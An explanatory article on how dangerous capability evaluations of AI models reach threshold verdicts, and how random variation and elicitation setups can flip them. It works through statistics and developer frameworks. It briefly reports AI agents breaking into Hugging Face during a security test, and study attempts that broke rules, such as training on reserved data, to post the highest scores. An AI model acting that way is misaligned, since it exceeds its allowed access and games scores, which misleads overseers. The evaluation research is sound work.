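# How random variation and elicitation choices change whether an AI model crosses a dangerous capability threshold

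## From test score to threshold verdict

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help cause severe harm, for example by guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or by breaking into well-defended computer systems. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, and government institutes and independent organisations run their own. The results help determine whether the developer must put stronger safeguards in place.

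A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, described in words in a developer's framework or a law, at which stronger safeguards become necessary. Many developers have set such thresholds in advance. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of twelve developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Amazon and NVIDIA. These frameworks are company policies, but laws now bear on them too. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

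Two evaluators can assess the same model against the same threshold and reach opposite conclusions. The disagreement comes from the steps between the threshold's wording and the conclusion.

### One test, step by step

OpenAI went through these steps publicly in August and September 2026 with its model Astra. The threshold was the Critical level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working code that exploits them. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal.

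Nobody can check this description directly without attacking critical systems, so evaluators choose tasks that stand in for it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes several such tasks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a second version from 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that had become public more recently. Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, where it found unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks.

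A task set is a fixed collection of problems, such as the 20 V8 flaws. This one matches the threshold only loosely, because it tests writing exploits for known flaws, while OpenAI's wording also includes finding the flaws. That is one reason the expert assessments mattered so much to the case.

The setup is everything in a test except the model and the tasks. It includes the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts, the scoring rule, the scaffold and the token budget. A language model on its own only produces text, and the scaffold is the software that lets it use tools, read the results and continue over many steps. The token budget is the most text the model may read and write during an attempt, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

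Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a test. A nurse does something similar when testing a patient's lungs with a peak-flow meter. The nurse shows the patient how to stand, urges them to blow as hard as they can, and records the best of three attempts, because a half-hearted puff would give a misleadingly low reading.

The model then attempts the tasks. An attempt is one try at one task, and a run is one attempt at every task in the set. Repeated runs rarely give exactly the same score, even when nothing in the setup changes. The spread of those scores is called the run-to-run variance.

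Evaluators can turn a model's attempts into a score in several ways. Pass@1 is the expected share of tasks that the model solves with one attempt each. Pass@k is the expected share that it solves at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the expected share that it solves in all k attempts. If a model has a 1/2 chance of solving each task on each independent attempt, its pass@1 is 1/2, its pass@3 is 7/8, and its pass^3 is 1/8. Some evaluators instead report a time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take such a person two hours.

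The next step is the cutoff, the test score that an evaluator treats as a sign that the model has reached the capability threshold or is near it. Developers call this a "threshold" too, which can be confusing. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, and Google has similar "alert thresholds", which may draw on expert opinion as well as scores.

In the last step, the verdict, the evaluator concludes that the model has crossed the capability threshold, that it has not, or that the evidence cannot show that it is below the threshold. In a driving test, the threshold is the ability to drive safely, the cutoff is the number of faults the examiner allows, and the verdict is the examiner's decision. A candidate can stay within the allowed number of faults and still be a dangerous driver.

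A verdict depends on more than the test score. At OpenAI, an internal panel of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper research. The panel also weighs other evidence, including how sound the tests were. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the panel's recommendations.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical level. By September 1, it had concluded that Astra did. OpenAI had run additional evaluations in the meantime, so this was not a flip, which is a change of verdict for the same model on the same tasks.

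### What the thresholds say, and what follows from crossing one

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two levels. High means that a model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and Critical means that it opens a new kind of route without ready precedent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) announced plans to develop the framework further, but the company still used the two levels in November. That month, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), it rated GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but rated only Astra High for self-improvement.

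The July 8 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) pairs each threshold with the company's own plans and with more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, uses "critical capability levels" for severe risks. In April 2026, Google added "tracked capability levels" for significant risks that may appear earlier. The table paraphrases a selection of these thresholds.

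| Developer | Threshold | What the model can do | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High, biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | Strong security, and safeguards against misuse before outside release |
| OpenAI | Critical, cybersecurity | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal | Safeguards during development as well; a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified them |
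| Anthropic | Non-novel chemical and biological weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, weapons of catastrophic potential | Filters on dangerous requests, access controls, security against theft of the model |
| Anthropic | Automated research and development | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or plausibly accounts for a doubling of the pace of AI progress | Close monitoring of internal AI development, ambitious security research, outside review of the company's risk reports |
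| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, level 1 | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | A structured safety argument and internal approval before outside release; a recommended level of security |
| Google | Cyber, level 1 | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | The same |

A developer may still release a model that crosses a threshold. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, two days after announcing the Critical verdict, and its *Safety overview* (2026) cites the stronger protections the company had added. Google accepts a model above a critical level if safeguards reduce the remaining risk enough, and for misuse risks it may consider what other public models can already do. Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans whatever its competitors do, but does not promise to follow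 its industry-wide recommendations if competitors do not.

The verdict depends heavily on words such as "meaningful", "significantly" and "many". Test scores cannot settle what these words mean, so two careful people could disagree about a close case even with identical scores. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It revised its definition of automated research in April 2026 and again in July, and calls that threshold difficult to put into practice. In February, under an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but added that ruling this out had become harder and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like.

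### A claim about the model, a score from the model and the setup

A verdict that a model is below a threshold means that people who get hold of it could not use it to do what the threshold describes. The score measures only how the model did with one prompt, one scaffold, one budget and one way of counting success. To infer the verdict from the score, an evaluator has to assume that nobody outside will get much more out of the model than the evaluator did.

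OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. It tries to raise that bound by testing with the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses. Google also tries to give its models suitable scaffolding and computing power, and warns that outsiders may put much more effort into elicitation than its own testers do. For AI research, however, Google does not expect other groups to try much harder than it does, so it may use its own rate of progress as evidence.

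In October 2024, Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as generating several answers and keeping the best, or prompting the model to reason in writing before answering. The company thought the tests were unlikely to have missed much, and began to track such gaps.

The exploit results OpenAI published for Astra came from the model with special access for advanced security work, and the company notes that they do not describe the default product. In separate tests that used tricks meant to get around the model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for disallowed cyber assistance. An evaluator with only the restricted version might record many failures and learn little about what the model can do.

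A high score therefore shows that the model has the ability, provided it did not cheat or remember the answers, but a low score may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the setup failed to bring it out. More generous testing can also make a score less accurate. If a test allows hundreds of attempts and an automatic checker picks out the one that worked, the score may overstate what an attacker without such a checker could achieve.

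Some thresholds also specify part of the test setup. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity refers to a "tool-augmented model" without listing the tools. Anthropic's research threshold requires that the model replace the company's researchers at no more than about five times their cost. Evaluators have to choose the rest of the setup, and two evaluators may choose differently.

### Two kinds of wrong verdict

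An evaluator can miss a dangerous model or flag a harmless one. OpenAI wants tests with "high precision and high recall". Precision is the share of flagged models that have crossed the threshold, so false alarms lower it. Recall is the share of models above the threshold that the tests flag, so misses lower it. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests it had specified in advance, writing that such tests could overlook emerging risks or be too conservative.

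Missing a dangerous capability can lead to deaths. By "severe harm", OpenAI means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Some misses are also hard to undo. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, others can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the weights even if a better test later finds the capability.

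False alarms waste money and time and disrupt useful work. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. The Astra verdict is not the only reason for this increase, since the company was also responding to an incident in which its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test. But after August 7, when it could not rule out the Critical level, OpenAI extended the monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. The extra computing therefore began with the uncertain verdict, more than three weeks before the firm one. OpenAI warns that the new checks can also slow or stop legitimate work, including that of people who defend computer systems. Google gives harm to innovation as a reason for not recommending tighter security at its cyber threshold.

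Lowering a cutoff catches more dangerous models but also flags more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. Only better tests reduce both errors at once. The public bears most of the harm from a missed dangerous model, while a false alarm hurts the developer and its customers, so a company and a government institute may reasonably want different cutoffs even when they agree on every score.

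Two evaluators often get different scores for the same model. Suppose a developer finds its model below a threshold, and a government institute then reports that it cannot confirm this. The institute may have chosen harder tasks, or tasks closer to a real attack. It may have used the developer's own tasks with a larger token budget, a better scaffold or more attempts. Or it may have repeated the developer's test exactly and got a different score by chance. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and readers cannot tell from the two verdicts alone which one applies.

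## When chance alone can flip a verdict

If two evaluators run the same tasks on the same model with the same setup, only chance can make their scores differ. How often their verdicts also differ depends on three numbers. The mean, m, is the score the model would average over endlessly many runs. The standard deviation, s, measures how far a typical run lands from that mean. The cutoff, c, is the lowest score at which a run "crosses". For simplicity, assume that the score alone decides the verdict.

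### The chance of a flip

Scores from repeated runs often follow a bell curve, which statisticians call the normal distribution. If the mean lies below the cutoff, a run crosses only when luck lifts it by at least c − m points, or (c − m)/s standard deviations. The probability of that is

p = Φ((m − c)/s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies to the left of a point z standard deviations from its centre. A negative z means a point left of the centre.

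If two evaluators make one run each, the first run crosses the cutoff and the second does not with probability p(1 − p). The reverse is equally likely, so the evaluators disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). This probability is highest, at 50%, when the mean is exactly on the cutoff, because each run then has an even chance of crossing.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) provides a realistic value for s. It repeated a set of 500 programming tasks ten times in each of twelve configurations and found a median standard deviation of 1.5 points. With that spread, a model whose mean is one point below the cutoff crosses it in about 25% of runs, and two evaluators disagree about 38% of the time. At three points below, the model crosses in about 2% of runs and the evaluators disagree less than 5% of the time. These figures assume that scores follow a bell curve,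 which seems fair. A standard test found no significant departure from one in 11 of the 12 configurations, although with ten runs each it could detect only large departures.

How often a test errs therefore depends on more than its cutoff. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) makes this point about factories that approve a production process when its measured quality passes a set value. The rates of false approval and false rejection both change with the process's true quality and the sample size. Similarly, an AI evaluator's false alarms are rare for a model far below the cutoff and common for one just below it.

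### Which tasks make a score vary

The spread in scores depends on how a model's chance of success varies across the tasks. For example, a test might have 20 tasks and a cutoff of 12. The model always solves five tasks, never solves another five, and has an even chance on each of the remaining ten. On average, it solves ten tasks, or 50%. To reach 12, it must solve at least seven of the ten uncertain tasks. Of the 1,024 equally likely outcomes for those ten tasks, 176 include seven or more successes. The model therefore crosses the threshold in 17% of runs, and two evaluators who each run the test once would reach different verdicts 28% of the time.

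If the model solves task i with probability pᵢ, and luck on one task does not affect another, the standard deviation of a run's score on N tasks is

s = √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / N

A task adds the most to the sum, 1/4, when the model solves it half the time, and nothing when the model always or never solves it. In the example, s is √(10 × 1/4)/20, or 7.9 points. Other mixes of tasks give the same mean but a very different spread.

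| Model's record on the 20 tasks | Mean score | Standard deviation | Chance of reaching 12 | Chance that two evaluators disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves 10, never solves 10 | 50% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Always solves 5, never solves 5, solves 10 half the time | 50% | 7.9 points | 17% | 28% |
| Solves all 20 half the time | 50% | 11.2 points | 25% | 38% |

The bottom row is the worst case for this mean. In general s cannot exceed √(m(1 − m)/N), with m written as a fraction, so an evaluator can calculate an upper limit on the spread from the mean and the number of tasks. To estimate the actual spread, the evaluator has to repeat the tasks. Wang (2025) notes in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that the standard deviation of a handful of run scores can be quite inaccurate, and that results for each question give a much better estimate.

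Chance can flip a verdict more easily on a small task set because each task makes up more of the score. With 500 tasks in the same proportions as the middle row, s would fall from 7.9 points to 1.6, and a model averaging 50% would almost never reach 60%. The bell curve is also less accurate for small sets because their scores move in steps. For the 20-task example, the formula with c at 12 tasks gives a 10% chance of crossing instead of 17%. Moving c to 11.5, halfway between the last failing score and the first passing one, removes most of the error.

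Some of the test sets that developers use to measure dangerous capabilities are even smaller. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a group of four network-attack challenges, in which one more success would raise the score by 25 percentage points.

### Averaging over several runs

An evaluator can reduce the noise by averaging several runs. The standard deviation of the average, called its standard error, is s/√R for R independent runs, so four runs halve the noise and nine cut it to a third. The table shows how often two evaluators would disagree if each averaged the same number of runs, with s at 1.5 points.

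| Distance from the mean to the cutoff | One run each | Four runs each | Nine runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 point | 38% | 17% | 4% |
| 2 points | 17% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| 3 points | 4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Averaging helps most when the mean is close to the cutoff but not on it. In the 20-task example, averaging ten runs reduces the chance of crossing the cutoff from 17% to about 1 in 25,000. Detecting small differences between systems can take many more runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point difference between two systems with 80% reliability takes about nine runs of each, and a one-point difference takes 36.

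Claude Opus 4.5 scored close to two of Anthropic's cutoffs. On 45 hard programming tasks, the cutoff was a pass rate above 50%, averaged over ten trials. The model solved 21 tasks and needed 23. If its true average was 21, with half the tasks having a 50% chance of being solved and the rest always or never solved, a single run would cross the cutoff about 26% of the time, and an average of ten runs only about 2% of the time. On a set of AI research tasks, the model scored 0.604 against a cutoff of 0.6. A repeat could easily have scored below the cutoff, unless scores on that set vary by only a few thousandths. A lower score would probably not have changed the verdict. Anthropic used the 0.6 cutoff only to rule the capability out, and it treated a higher score as a reason to look more closely. It then concluded, partly from a survey of its own staff, that the model had not crossed the threshold.

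Language models pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores, since this also changes how the model behaves. Suppose that on a true-or-false test, the model's chance of a right answer varies evenly from 1/3 to 1 across the questions. Its expected score is 2/3. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it gets every question above 1/2 right and every other question wrong, which raises its expected score to 3/4. In practice, temperature zero also doesn't make runs identical, for reasons the next section explains.

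### These tasks, or all tasks like them

So far the 20 tasks have been fixed. But a capability threshold is about what people could do with a model in the world, where they will face other tasks. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, therefore treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The uncertainty in a score then has two parts:

variance of the score = (V + A/K) / N

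V measures how much the model's chance of success varies across tasks, A is the average randomness of its answers on a given task, and K is the number of attempts per task. More attempts shrink only the variance that comes from A. If the model's chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, V is 1/12 and A is 1/6. In that case, four attempts per task halve the total variance compared with one, but no number of attempts can remove more than two-thirds of it.

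In the middle row of the 20-task table, V and A both equal 1/8. The score from a single run has a standard error of 11.2 points as an estimate for the wider population of tasks, and endless repetition on the same 20 tasks would only reduce this to 7.9. In the top row, every run gives exactly 50%, yet the standard error for the wider population is still 11.2 points, because another draw of 20 tasks might have included eight or thirteen that the model can solve instead of ten.

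The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) calls performance on the fixed questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all similar questions "generalized accuracy". The usual error bar, the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √N, is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two evaluators who want to know whether chance explains their disagreement on a shared task set should use the narrower error bar, because the choice of tasks cannot explain a difference between results on the same tasks. Someone who wants to know whether the verdict is true needs the wider error bar. Wang allows an exception where the questions themselves are the goal, as in a driving theory test with published questions.

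The choice of tasks in a test can affect an AI system's score more than random variation in its answers. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, took the recorded results of 129 AI systems on the same 500 programming tasks and repeatedly picked 40 tasks at random. A system's score typically had a standard deviation of 7.1 points across these samples, even though its answers stayed the same.

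Related tasks make this worse, since a model that fails one will often fail the others. If tasks come in groups of v, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, the variance of the score grows by a factor of roughly 1 + (v − 1)ρ. In Qiu's data, the standard deviation for 100 maths problems was 2.7 points when each came from a different template and 9.2 when they came from only ten. Forty programming tasks from two software projects gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random. A set of 40 hacking challenges that all exploit a few kinds of flaw could likewise provide much less evidence than its size suggests.

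Even the wider error bar assumes that tasks were drawn at random, but evaluators of dangerous capabilities usually choose or write them by hand. They can't use any formula for sampling error to tell whether those tasks resemble a real attack.

### Error bars on small task sets

Miller recommends publishing a standard error with every score and taking 1.96 standard errors on either side as a 95% confidence interval. If evaluators repeated the whole evaluation many times, about 95% of these intervals should contain the true value. The method relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve.

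The approximation is unreliable when there are few tasks. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known success rates and found that, at 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If a model solves 0 out of 20 tasks, the method gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that the model can never succeed. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which for 0 out of 20 runs from 0% to 16%, or a Bayesian interval, which gives almost the same range.

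The two papers largely agree. Miller assumes a large number of questions and suggests at least 1,000 for new tests, while Bowyer and colleagues accept the central limit theorem for tests with thousands of questions. But expert-written tests of dangerous skills rarely come near that size, so Bowyer and colleagues' criticism applies to most of them.

A score of zero needs particular care because evaluators may read it as proof of safety. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 36% chance of failing 20 in a row. By the "rule of three", if a model fails all n independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this rule to tests that count harmful outputs. If 520 prompts produce no harmful outputs, the true rate could still be as high as 0.57%, or about one in 174.

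When the interval includes the cutoff, the test has not settled whether the model meets it. In *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of medical knowledge with a pass mark of 95%, GPT-6 Astra Pro scored 92.7%, but its interval extended above the pass mark, so the result was "undecided". At the same score, the test would have needed about 350 questions to show that the model fell short. Two errors in the answer key could also have changed the verdict to a fail. Unlike random variation, such errors affect every run in the same way.

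### What repetition leaves in place

Weak elicitation affects every run too. Suppose a model would average 62% with the best available setup, the cutoff is 60% and s is 1.5 points. A single run with the best setup crosses the cutoff 91% of the time. If an evaluator's setup loses five points, perhaps because the prompt is unclear, the mean drops to 57% and a single run crosses only 2% of the time. Averaging nine runs makes the wrong verdict almost certain, because the chance of crossing falls to about one in a billion.

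If a setup lowers a model's score by b points, the typical error after R runs is √(b² + s²/R), where s is the standard deviation between runs. In this example, the error falls only from 5.2 points after one run to 5.0 after nine, because more runs shrink only the s²/R term.

OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* (2025) reports that o3-mini scored 0% on a test of whether it could reproduce code changes made by the company's own engineers. OpenAI suspected that the model followed instructions poorly and was confused about the format for using tools, since it often tried to call a tool that did not exist. Further runs with the same setup would probably also have scored close to 0%, and that agreement would have made the result look precise.

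Physicists call this kind of error systematic. Seryakov, a former particle physicist at CERN, argues that AI papers often neglect it and that it needs to be treated separately from Miller's statistical error bars. An evaluator who knows roughly how large the shortfall is can allow for it, for instance by setting a safety margin below the cutoff, but the correction can be too large. In some tests, OpenAI counts GPT-6 Astra's refusals as successes to get a cautious upper bound. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* (2026) suggests that this scoring explains the few large jumps in Astra's biology results.

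Repetition can still help two evaluators find out why they disagree. If both use the same tasks and each averages more runs, a disagreement due to chance will usually disappear, unless the mean is almost exactly on the cutoff, while one due to their setups will become more consistent. In the example above, an evaluator with the best setup and one with the weaker setup disagree 89% of the time after one run each, and almost always after nine. But if both use the weaker setup, they will agree that the model is below the cutoff, and only a change of setup can reveal the mistake.

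## Why identical runs give different scores

Unlike most programs, language models usually produce different outputs from the same input, because they choose their words partly at random and because the computers that run them can round numbers differently from one run to the next. When a test has the model use tools, scores can also vary because the tools respond differently or the machine runs out of time or memory.

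### Random choice of tokens

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token in its vocabulary it computes a score, z, and software converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature. The software then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. Two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1 have probabilities of 69% and 31% at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the software skips the draw and takes the token with the highest score.

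Two long attempts at the same task soon differ, even when most token choices are nearly certain. If they have a 99% chance of choosing the same token at each position, the chance that they are still identical is 37% after 100 tokens and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000.

### Rounding and batching

Temperature 0 removes the random draw, but small differences in arithmetic remain. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a computer that kept three significant digits would add 4 to 1,000 and round the sum back to 1,000, and the same would happen if it then added another 4. If it added the two 4s together first, it would get 1,008 and round that to 1,010.

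To run a model, processors add up long lists of numbers in parallel. The order of addition affects rounding, and it can depend on the hardware and on the batch, which is the group of requests that a server processes together. On a shared service, the batch can include other customers' requests, which the evaluator can't control. The rounding differences are tiny and usually change nothing, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, they can change which token ranks first. The model then continues from a different text.

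Bjarnason and colleagues measured how early two attempts at the same programming task diverge. With the model DeepSWE-preview, the attempts typically first differed at the 5th token at temperature 1 and at the 56th token, a sentence or two later, at temperature 0.

Evaluators who rent access to a model may also not know when its build changes. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) fixed the version of every scaffold and the name of every model, but the hosting services did not record which build of a model answered. A new build is a change of setup, but to the evaluator it looks the same as run-to-run variance.

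### Tools and environments

A test in which a model acts over many steps needs a computer with files, software packages and sometimes a simulated network. The same command can produce different output on two attempts, for instance if a download fails or a background process finishes late. Bjarnason and colleagues list tools and timing as possible sources of variation but do not measure how much each contributes.

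Test environments also change over time. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* describes corrections to 28 of 89 command-line tasks. Some were needed because outside software had changed after the tasks were written, others because the instructions did not match the tests that scored the answers. Two evaluators who run the same tasks a year apart may get different scores even though neither has changed anything.

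Sometimes part of a test never runs. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, infrastructure problems led OpenAI to run only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models. A model that solved 334 of those 477 tasks would score 70%, but its score on the full set could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on the missing 23. Scores also depend on whether evaluators count a crashed attempt as a failure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review of 164 scholarly works and many practitioners' records, concludes that many apparent model failures come from other parts of the system.

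### Machine limits and timeouts

When a test has a time limit, differences in speed between runs can change the score. If a model needs between 50 and 70 minutes for a task and the limit is one hour, it will sometimes pass and sometimes fail, although it would always finish if given 70 minutes. A slower or busier machine produces more failures under the same limit.

Time limits can have a large effect on scores. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on ten Terminal-Bench tasks with 100 different sets of written advice. It succeeded in 39.7% of attempts under the tasks' original time limits and in 49.2% when each attempt could last two hours. That gap comes from a change in setup, but attempts that finish close to a time limit also increase the variation between identical runs.

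Terminal-Bench's maintainers tried to remove this cause of variation in version 4.0. They first ran the tasks with far more computing resources than necessary, then chose settings generous enough not to affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which the strongest models rarely reach. They report fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0, and less noise as a result. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 still ran out of time occasionally. Its working time varied widely, and it used 21.6 billion tokens on the tasks, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5.

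### How a small difference grows

Every token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. An early difference can therefore change which command the model issues, what it learns from the output, and what it tries afterwards.

Bjarnason and colleagues traced this process in one task, which asked for a small addition to the web framework Django. They ran the model Qwen3-32B twice at temperature 0. The first 93 tokens were identical, but then the plans diverged. In one run, the model planned to search for a particular piece of code. It searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the other, it planned to look through Django's source. It searched a whole directory, studied the code more widely and solved the task.

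Runs can also differ in how much computing the model uses. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka gave each attempt the same computing budget, but some used less than a quarter of it because the model chose methods that needed less computing. Attempts that used more of the budget tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55 (1 would mean that ranking attempts by computing used and by score gave the same order). This doesn't prove that extra computing caused the higher scores, since a model may keep going because its search is already going well.

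Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to vary more, because a difference between runs has more steps in which to grow. They did not test this, and it may not be true for every model. Suppose a task has 32 steps and the model must get every one right. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it completes the task in 3% of attempts. At 98% per step it completes 52%, and at 99.9% it completes 97%. Outcomes therefore vary a great deal at 98% and very little at 90% or 99.9%. Real tasks are more forgiving, because a model can notice a mistake and try again, but the example shows how a modest gain in per-step reliability can make a model that almost always fails a task succeed almost every time.

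### How large the spread is

Bjarnason and colleagues repeated programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix a reported problem in real software and automated tests check the repair. Their 60,000 attempts covered three models with publicly available weights: Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for programming; and the larger Devstral-2. They ran each model in two scaffolds and at two temperatures, 0 and the one its developers recommend, which gives the twelve configurations.

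The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. With the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs picked at random would differ by about 1.7 points on average.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not eliminate the variation between runs. In one scaffold, Qwen3-32B averaged 22.3% at temperature 0, with runs ranging from 19.8% to 25.2%. In the other scaffold, the standard deviation of its scores rose from 0.7 points at the recommended temperature to 1.2 at temperature 0, though with ten runs at each temperature, chance could easily explain the rise.

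Temperature did change some models' average scores. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0 in the same scaffold. It would have crossed a 25% cutoff in every run at temperature 1 and in none at temperature 0. Devstral-2 scored 63.5% at its recommended temperature of 0.2 and 63.8% at 0, a difference well within the noise, but its temperature changed much less.

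The number of runs needed to tell two systems apart follows from the spread. For a true difference of d points, it is roughly

n = 16s²/d²

runs of each system. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time. At the median spread, the formula gives the nine and 36 runs mentioned earlier. At the smallest spread in the study, 0.7 points, 8 runs would be enough to detect one point, and at the largest, 1.8 points, it would take 51. A comparison with a fixed cutoff needs only about half as many, because the cutoff does not vary.

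In a study published in September 2026, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka repeated a single task many more times. The model had to improve a program that predicts whether a US flight will leave late, and the researchers scored the result on a million flights the model had not seen. They ran 584 attempts, all with open-weight models. In the main experiment, they ran each combination of three scaffolds and two models (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash) 52 times.

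The score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Across attempts with a typical pairing of model and scaffold, its standard deviation was 0.0107, which is larger than the 0.0095 gap between the averages of the best and worst pairings. In comparisons of two scaffolds on the same model, with three attempts each, the weaker scaffold came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the two scaffolds apart reliably would take about 39 to 113 attempts with each.

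In the same data, every attempt that followed the rules improved on the original program, so a single attempt was enough to show that the model could improve it at all. Ten of the 312 attempts in the main experiment broke the rules, for example by training on data reserved for checking the program. Those ten included the seven highest scores, so an evaluator who looked only at the best attempt would have seen one that broke the rules.

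A November 2026 paper by Zeng and colleagues covered more kinds of work. They studied methods by which a model rewrites its own prompts, notes or scaffold, and tested them on six models: GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.2. They ran the expensive Terminal-Bench tests only on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Luna and Terra. In earlier papers on such methods, the best method typically scored 3.4 points higher than its closest rival. The table shows how many runs it would take to detect that difference. The first row applies the formula above to Bjarnason and colleagues' median spread, and the other rows give Zeng and colleagues' figures.

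| Task set | Type of work | Tasks | Runs of each system | Attempts in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 500 | 3 | about 1,500 |
| SpreadsheetBench | Editing spreadsheets | 281 | 5 | about 1,400 |
| OfficeQA | Answering questions from US Treasury documents | 148 | 10 | about 1,500 |
| ALFWorld | Household chores in a text simulation | 67 | 19 | about 1,300 |
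| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line work | 53 | 23 | about 1,200 |

The last four rows include some extra variation because a self-improvement method produces a different prompt or scaffold each time it runs. This matters little for Terminal-Bench, where repeated tests of an unchanged system typically had a standard deviation of 3.5 to 4.0 points. That variation alone would require 17 to 22 runs.

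The number of runs varies nearly eightfold, but the total number of attempts hardly changes. By the earlier formula for the spread, s² is A/N, where A is the average of p(1 − p) across the N tasks. The total number of attempts is therefore

nN = 16A/d²

with d as a fraction, and the number of tasks drops out. The totals in the table imply that A is about 0.1, well below its maximum of 0.25, because the models almost always or almost never solve many of the tasks.

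### What carries over to dangerous capability tests

None of these studies tested a dangerous capability. The same causes of variation apply to any test in which a model uses tools, but how much scores vary depends on the tasks and the model. Zeng and colleagues found that stronger models scored more consistently mainly when they could already solve nearly every task.

Tests of dangerous capabilities often have far fewer tasks, so they need more runs. With 20 tasks and A at 0.1, detecting a ten-point difference between two systems would take about eight runs of each, or 160 attempts per system. If the tasks were at the edge of the model's ability, A would approach 0.25 and the number would rise to 20 runs. Scores are therefore likely to vary most between runs on the tests that matter most when a verdict is close.

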